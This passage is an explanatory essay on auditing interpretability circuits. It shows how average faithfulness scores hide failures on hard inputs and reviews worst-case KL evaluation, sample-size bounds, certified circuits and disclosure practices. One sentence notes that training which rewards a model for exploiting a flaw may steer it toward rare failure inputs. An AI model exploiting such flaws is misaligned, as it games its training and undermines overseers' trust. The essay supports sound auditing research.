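Suppose the circuit has a faithfulness of 0.95 on easy inputs and 0.27 on hard ones. Gaps this large do occur. In Qwen2.5-7B, Rai and colleagues found a circuit that scored 0.93 on questions about the first pair in a list and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. If 5% of the test inputs are hard, the average is

0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.27 ≈ 0.92

This easily passes the usual threshold of 80%. The circuit would still pass if 22% of the inputs were hard. Even a circuit that recovered nothing on hard inputs would pass if they made up 15% of the test set.

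Hard inputs can count for even less than their share of the dataset. If researchers average the logit differences before dividing, each input counts in proportion to the gap between the full model and the empty circuit. With a gap of 5 on easy inputs and 0.5 on hard ones, the overall score in this example rises to 0.946, almost the same as with no hard inputs.

A random sample of inputs may contain no hard ones. If 1% of inputs are hard, a sample of 100 has a 0.99^100, or about 37%, chance of containing none. It takes 299 inputs to have a 95% chance of including at least one. A single hard input barely changes the average score, so the auditor also needs to see the score for each input.

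### Judging a circuit by its worst inputs

In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proposed looking at the inputs on which a circuit differs most from the full model. They tested three published circuits:

- The *name-prediction* circuit in GPT-2 small.
- A *greater-than* circuit, also in GPT-2 small, for sentences such as "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16", where the next number has to be above 94.
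- A *docstring* circuit in a four-layer model without MLPs. The model reads a Python function with a partial description of its parameters, and has to name the next parameter.

For each task, the test used 1,000 ordinary inputs and 1,000 corrupted ones, and covered all one million pairs. Each run gave the model the ordinary input and replaced all activity outside the circuit with activity from the corrupted input.

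They used the *KL divergence* to measure how much the circuit's predictions differed from the model's. It is 0 if the two give every word the same probability, and it grows as the circuit gives less probability to the model's most probable words. If the model gave one word a probability of 1, a divergence of k would mean that the circuit gave that word a probability of e^−k.

| | Name prediction | Docstring | Greater-than |
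|---|---|---|---|
| Any combination: mean | 5.15 | 3.91 | 2.09 |
| Any combination: 99th percentile | 9.25 | 8.03 | 4.23 |
| Any combination: maximum | 14.64 | 12.07 | 5.31 |
| Matched inputs: mean | 0.59 | 1.38 | 0.08 |
| Matched inputs: 99th percentile | 2.49 | 4.57 | 0.33 |
| Matched inputs: maximum | 8.83 | 9.97 | 0.60 |

The last three rows use corrupted inputs that match the ordinary ones more closely, as in the tests the circuits had originally passed. In the name task, for example, both sentences mention the same place and object. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend the harsher test because, according to the published account, the circuit doesn't use the place or the object. The comparison shows that much of the average divergence comes from the choice of corrupted input. But even with matched inputs, the largest divergence in the name task was 15 times the mean.

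In the ten worst combinations for the name task, the full model always favoured the right name, while the circuit favoured "them" in eight. These sentences often involved romantic objects, including a kiss in four and a necklace in two. When uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso grouped all the results by object, the circuit also did especially badly on these two. The researchers suggest that parts of the model outside the circuit are inactive in most contexts but respond to romantic ones.

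That is only a hypothesis, and it doesn't cover every failure. The other four sentences were about a basketball, and five of the ten combinations used the same corrupted input. The docstring failures depended even more on the corrupted input. Seven of the ten worst used the same one, which had "file" among its parameters. The circuit tended to output "file" even though the function it was given had no such parameter.

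The greater-than circuit was much more reliable. Even in its ten worst cases, its most likely answer matched the model's. As one might expect, these cases occurred when the ordinary input had a late year such as 1694 and the corrupted one ended in 01, which makes almost any two-digit ending valid. If the model spread its probability evenly over 95–99 and the circuit spread its own evenly over 02–99, the divergence would be log(98/5), or about 3.0, which accounts for a good part of the maximum of 5.31.

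A sentence about giving someone a kiss is no harder to process, by any obvious measure of difficulty, than one about giving them a drink. An auditor who tests only the longest or most complicated inputs, and skips ordinary ones like these, could therefore miss the circuit's worst failures.

### How many samples a worst-case bound needs

A finite sample can't bound the maximum divergence over all possible inputs, but it can bound a high percentile. To get a number that is at least as large as the true 99th percentile with 95% confidence, Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso use a slightly higher percentile of the sample. With a margin of 0.005, this is the 99.5th percentile, and they calculate that 1,049 independent samples are enough.

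About ten of these samples should come from the worst 1% of the distribution. The bound is the sixth-highest divergence in the sample, so it fails only if five or fewer come from the worst 1%, which happens slightly less than 5% of the time. Rarer failures require far more samples. Bounding the 99.9th percentile with 99.9% confidence and a margin of 0.0005 takes 31,236.

The million combinations in the main experiment reuse the same inputs, so they aren't a million independent samples. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest treating them as 1,000, which gives about 93% confidence for the 99th percentile.

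A bound of this kind applies only to the distribution the samples came from. If an auditor samples sums of two-digit numbers, the bound provides no guarantee about sums of eight-digit numbers. If the auditor samples a mixture in which fewer than 1% of the sums are long, the circuit could fail on every long sum without violating a bound on the 99th percentile. Attackers may also seek out rare inputs, and training that rewards a model for exploiting a flaw may steer the model toward them, so a failure can matter more than its frequency in ordinary use suggests.

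Sampling each difficulty level separately is better. Each level needs 1,736 samples for 99% confidence with the same margin. Five levels need 8,680 samples in total, and the chance that any of the five bounds fails is at most 5%.

### What a certified circuit guarantees

A circuit can also change when researchers swap a few of the examples they used to find it. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) offers a guarantee against this. The method deletes each example in the dataset with probability p, runs an ordinary circuit search on the rest, and repeats both steps 1,000 times. A component is *certified in* if it appears in more than a share τ of the circuits, and *certified out* if it is absent from more than that share. The method abstains on the others and leaves them out of the final circuit.

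Changing r examples can affect a search only if at least one of them survives the deletion, which has probability 1 − p^r. A component that appears in more than a share τ of the circuits therefore keeps its majority as long as 1 − p^r is no more than τ − 0.5. The largest r that satisfies this is the *certified radius*:

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

With τ = 0.9 and p = 0.99, r is 50, so no combination of 50 insertions, deletions or replacements in the dataset can reverse the majority decision about a certified component. This guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence rather than certainty because the method estimates the shares from a limited number of runs. The component could still fall below the threshold τ after such changes, since the proof covers only the majority decision.

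This guarantee covers which components the search selects, not how closely the circuit matches the model on any input. It can even certify the exclusion of components that matter only on hard inputs. Suppose the dataset has 95 easy prompts and 5 hard ones, and the search selects a connection only if at least one hard prompt survives deletion. With a deletion probability of p = 0.99, that happens in about 5% of runs, so the connection is certified as excluded. If we replaced 50 of the easy prompts with hard ones, a hard prompt would survive in 42% of runs, and the majority would still exclude the connection.

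In practice, the method produced smaller circuits that worked on new prompts. On three tasks in GPT-2 small, Anani and colleagues matched the perfect accuracy of ordinary circuits with 38–75% fewer connections. They also tested the circuits on sentences the search had not used, which contained distracting clauses. In the hardest version of the name task, one woman repeatedly asks another about a necklace before the second woman gives it away. On these sentences, the certified circuit was right 91% of the time and the ordinary circuit 85%.

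Anani and colleagues count this as better generalisation, but the full model was right only 79% of the time. The certified circuit was therefore right and the model wrong on at least 12% of the sentences. This is useful to someone who wants an accurate small network, but an auditor wants to know why the model fails, and the circuit can't explain errors it doesn't make. Anani and colleagues warn that people might mistake certified circuits for complete accounts of a model.

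*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) proves for some image models that a fixed circuit's output stays within a chosen tolerance of the model's for every input in a continuous region around given examples. That region can contain every slightly altered version of a picture. A proof of this kind around easy examples would not cover the hard ones, because a seven-step path is not a slightly altered three-step path.

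### When findings carry over

Several proposals from 2025 address when a claim about a mechanism holds beyond the cases researchers examined. One of them, Sun's measure of circuit stability, weights each part of a task by its probability, so it explicitly disregards instability between improbable parts. Suppose the circuits for two parts have a correlation of 0.9 if both parts are easy or both are hard, and 0.2 if one is easy and the other is hard. If 5% of inputs are hard, the average over randomly chosen pairs is still 0.83. Weighting by probability makes sense for predicting typical performance, but the high average could reassure an auditor about the hard inputs, where the model's method changes.

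In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) asks when a finding about one model should hold for another. Two models' components might correspond in their function, their position in the network, when they develop in training, their connections to other components, or the geometry of their weights. Trott examined nine training runs at each of four sizes of Pythia, looking for attention heads that attend to the previous token. These heads consistently emerged after about 1,000 training steps, but often in different layers.

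These comparisons are between models, and Trott mentions different prompts only as a possible extension. The distinctions are still useful for comparing easy and hard inputs. In the path-finding network, the last two heads keep their position on long paths but change their function. A test based on the assumption that they were still climbing made the network give wrong answers with high confidence. In the copying task, by contrast, Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the complete circuits for common and rare words differed but shared a core that worked for both.

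The best evidence that ordinary inputs can mislead comes from Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*. They trained 270 small transformers to judge strings of brackets. Every training string was either properly nested, like "(())", or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a network could get every string right by checking the nesting or just by counting. The researchers then tested the networks on strings such as "())(", which has equal numbers of each bracket but is wrongly nested.

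All the networks were at least 99% accurate on ordinary strings. On the new ones, most either rejected the strings because of the nesting or accepted them because of the count. But a few one-layer networks used a cruder heuristic and accepted any string that began with an opening bracket. They can't have relied on this rule for ordinary strings, because it accepts half of the invalid ones. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early training and that the networks suppress it only on familiar inputs.

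The effects of ablation on ordinary strings poorly predicted its effects on the new ones. When Li and colleagues forced every attention head to attend equally to all earlier tokens, accuracy on ordinary strings fell by an average of 0.6%. On the new strings, the same change had large effects, some harmful and some helpful. Across networks, the correlation between the two effects was only 0.24. An auditor who ablated these heads on ordinary strings might have dismissed them as unimportant.

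Yet the heads' behaviour on ordinary strings helped predict which rule a network would apply to the new ones. Networks with heads that picked out the positions where a string had more closing than opening brackets so far usually applied the nesting rule. This held even though one type of these heads made the nesting rule work less well, so a pattern can predict behaviour without producing it. But Li and colleagues could establish the link because they had hundreds of similar networks and knew the candidate rules, advantages that someone auditing a single language model usually lacks.

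Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, use a known mechanism to predict whether a model's answer is correct. In the name task, Llama-3-8B normally works out whether the right name came first or second. To test a new sentence, they take the activity that carries this information and patch it into several sentences that the model gets right. If the outputs change as expected, the usual mechanism is probably intact, and they predict that the model answers the new sentence correctly. Otherwise they predict an error.

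They tested this on five tasks with ten kinds of unfamiliar input. The score was the probability that the method ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. When they used names from another language, the model's accuracy fell from 98% to 83%. The patching method scored 0.997 there, compared with 0.767 for the model's own confidence. It scored highest in eight of the ten settings. The advantage was smaller where researchers know less about the mechanism. On multiple-choice questions with distracting text, for example, the scores were 0.810 and 0.770.

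Huang and colleagues changed details that shouldn't affect the answer, such as spelling or wording, but didn't increase the number of steps. Their method also can't identify what takes over when the usual mechanism fails. But with their method, an auditor can use a circuit found on easy inputs to check whether the model is still doing what it did on those inputs.

An auditor can sometimes tell from the mechanism where to look for failures. The path-finding network's depth indicated how far its main search could go, and Quirke and Barez correctly predicted from their one-layer adder's circuit that long carries would cause errors. The researchers could make these predictions because they had worked out what each step does and how far it reaches, and a list of important components with a high faithfulness score would not have been enough.

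### What an audit report should state

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should name the exact quantity an experiment estimates and the intervention they used. An ablation can show how much a behaviour changes on average over the tested prompts. Extending the result to other prompts requires further assumptions about what stays the same.

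Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, want papers to list the assumptions behind their conclusions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusions would change if it failed. One assumption they identify in patching studies is that the patch doesn't activate a dormant parallel circuit. Hard inputs may also activate a circuit that is dormant on easy ones.

Lin and Liu report that none of the 30 papers in their larger audit had a section on these assumptions. That figure is weak evidence, because the two coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details. A smaller audit searched the main text of ten papers and found no such section in any of them, although six discussed some assumptions. Lin and Liu chose those ten papers deliberately, so the result doesn't show how common the omission is.

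For an auditor, the most useful disclosures concern difficulty. The table shows what a short statement could contain for a circuit that recalls names from a list, with invented results:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The circuit reproduces the model's predictions, including its errors, on lists of 2 to 10 pairs |
| Difficulty range | Lists of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 pairs, with 1,736 independent prompts at each length |
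| Average faithfulness | 0.95 at 2 pairs, falling to 0.84 at 10 |
| Worst case | 99th percentile of the KL divergence at most 0.9 at 2 pairs and 4.1 at 10, with the ten worst prompts attached |
| Transfer | The circuit found at 2 pairs scores 0.58 at 10 pairs, where the circuit found at 10 pairs scores 0.86 |
| Test conditions | Only the circuit's own connections stay active, and the rest take their values from matched prompts |
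| Untested region | More than 10 pairs, repeated names, and other text between the pairs |

The statement should include the test conditions because they can change the score a lot. Bayat Makou and colleagues note that most studies use source-level evaluation, which can make a circuit look more complete than it is. The results above for matched and unmatched inputs show that the source of the replacement activity also affects the score.

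In this example, an auditor would reject the claim for lists of ten pairs because of the worst-case and transfer results, even though the average passes the 80% threshold. If users will give the model lists of 50 pairs, which were not tested, the auditor should ask for new tests at that length, because the circuit provides no direct evidence about how the model will handle them.
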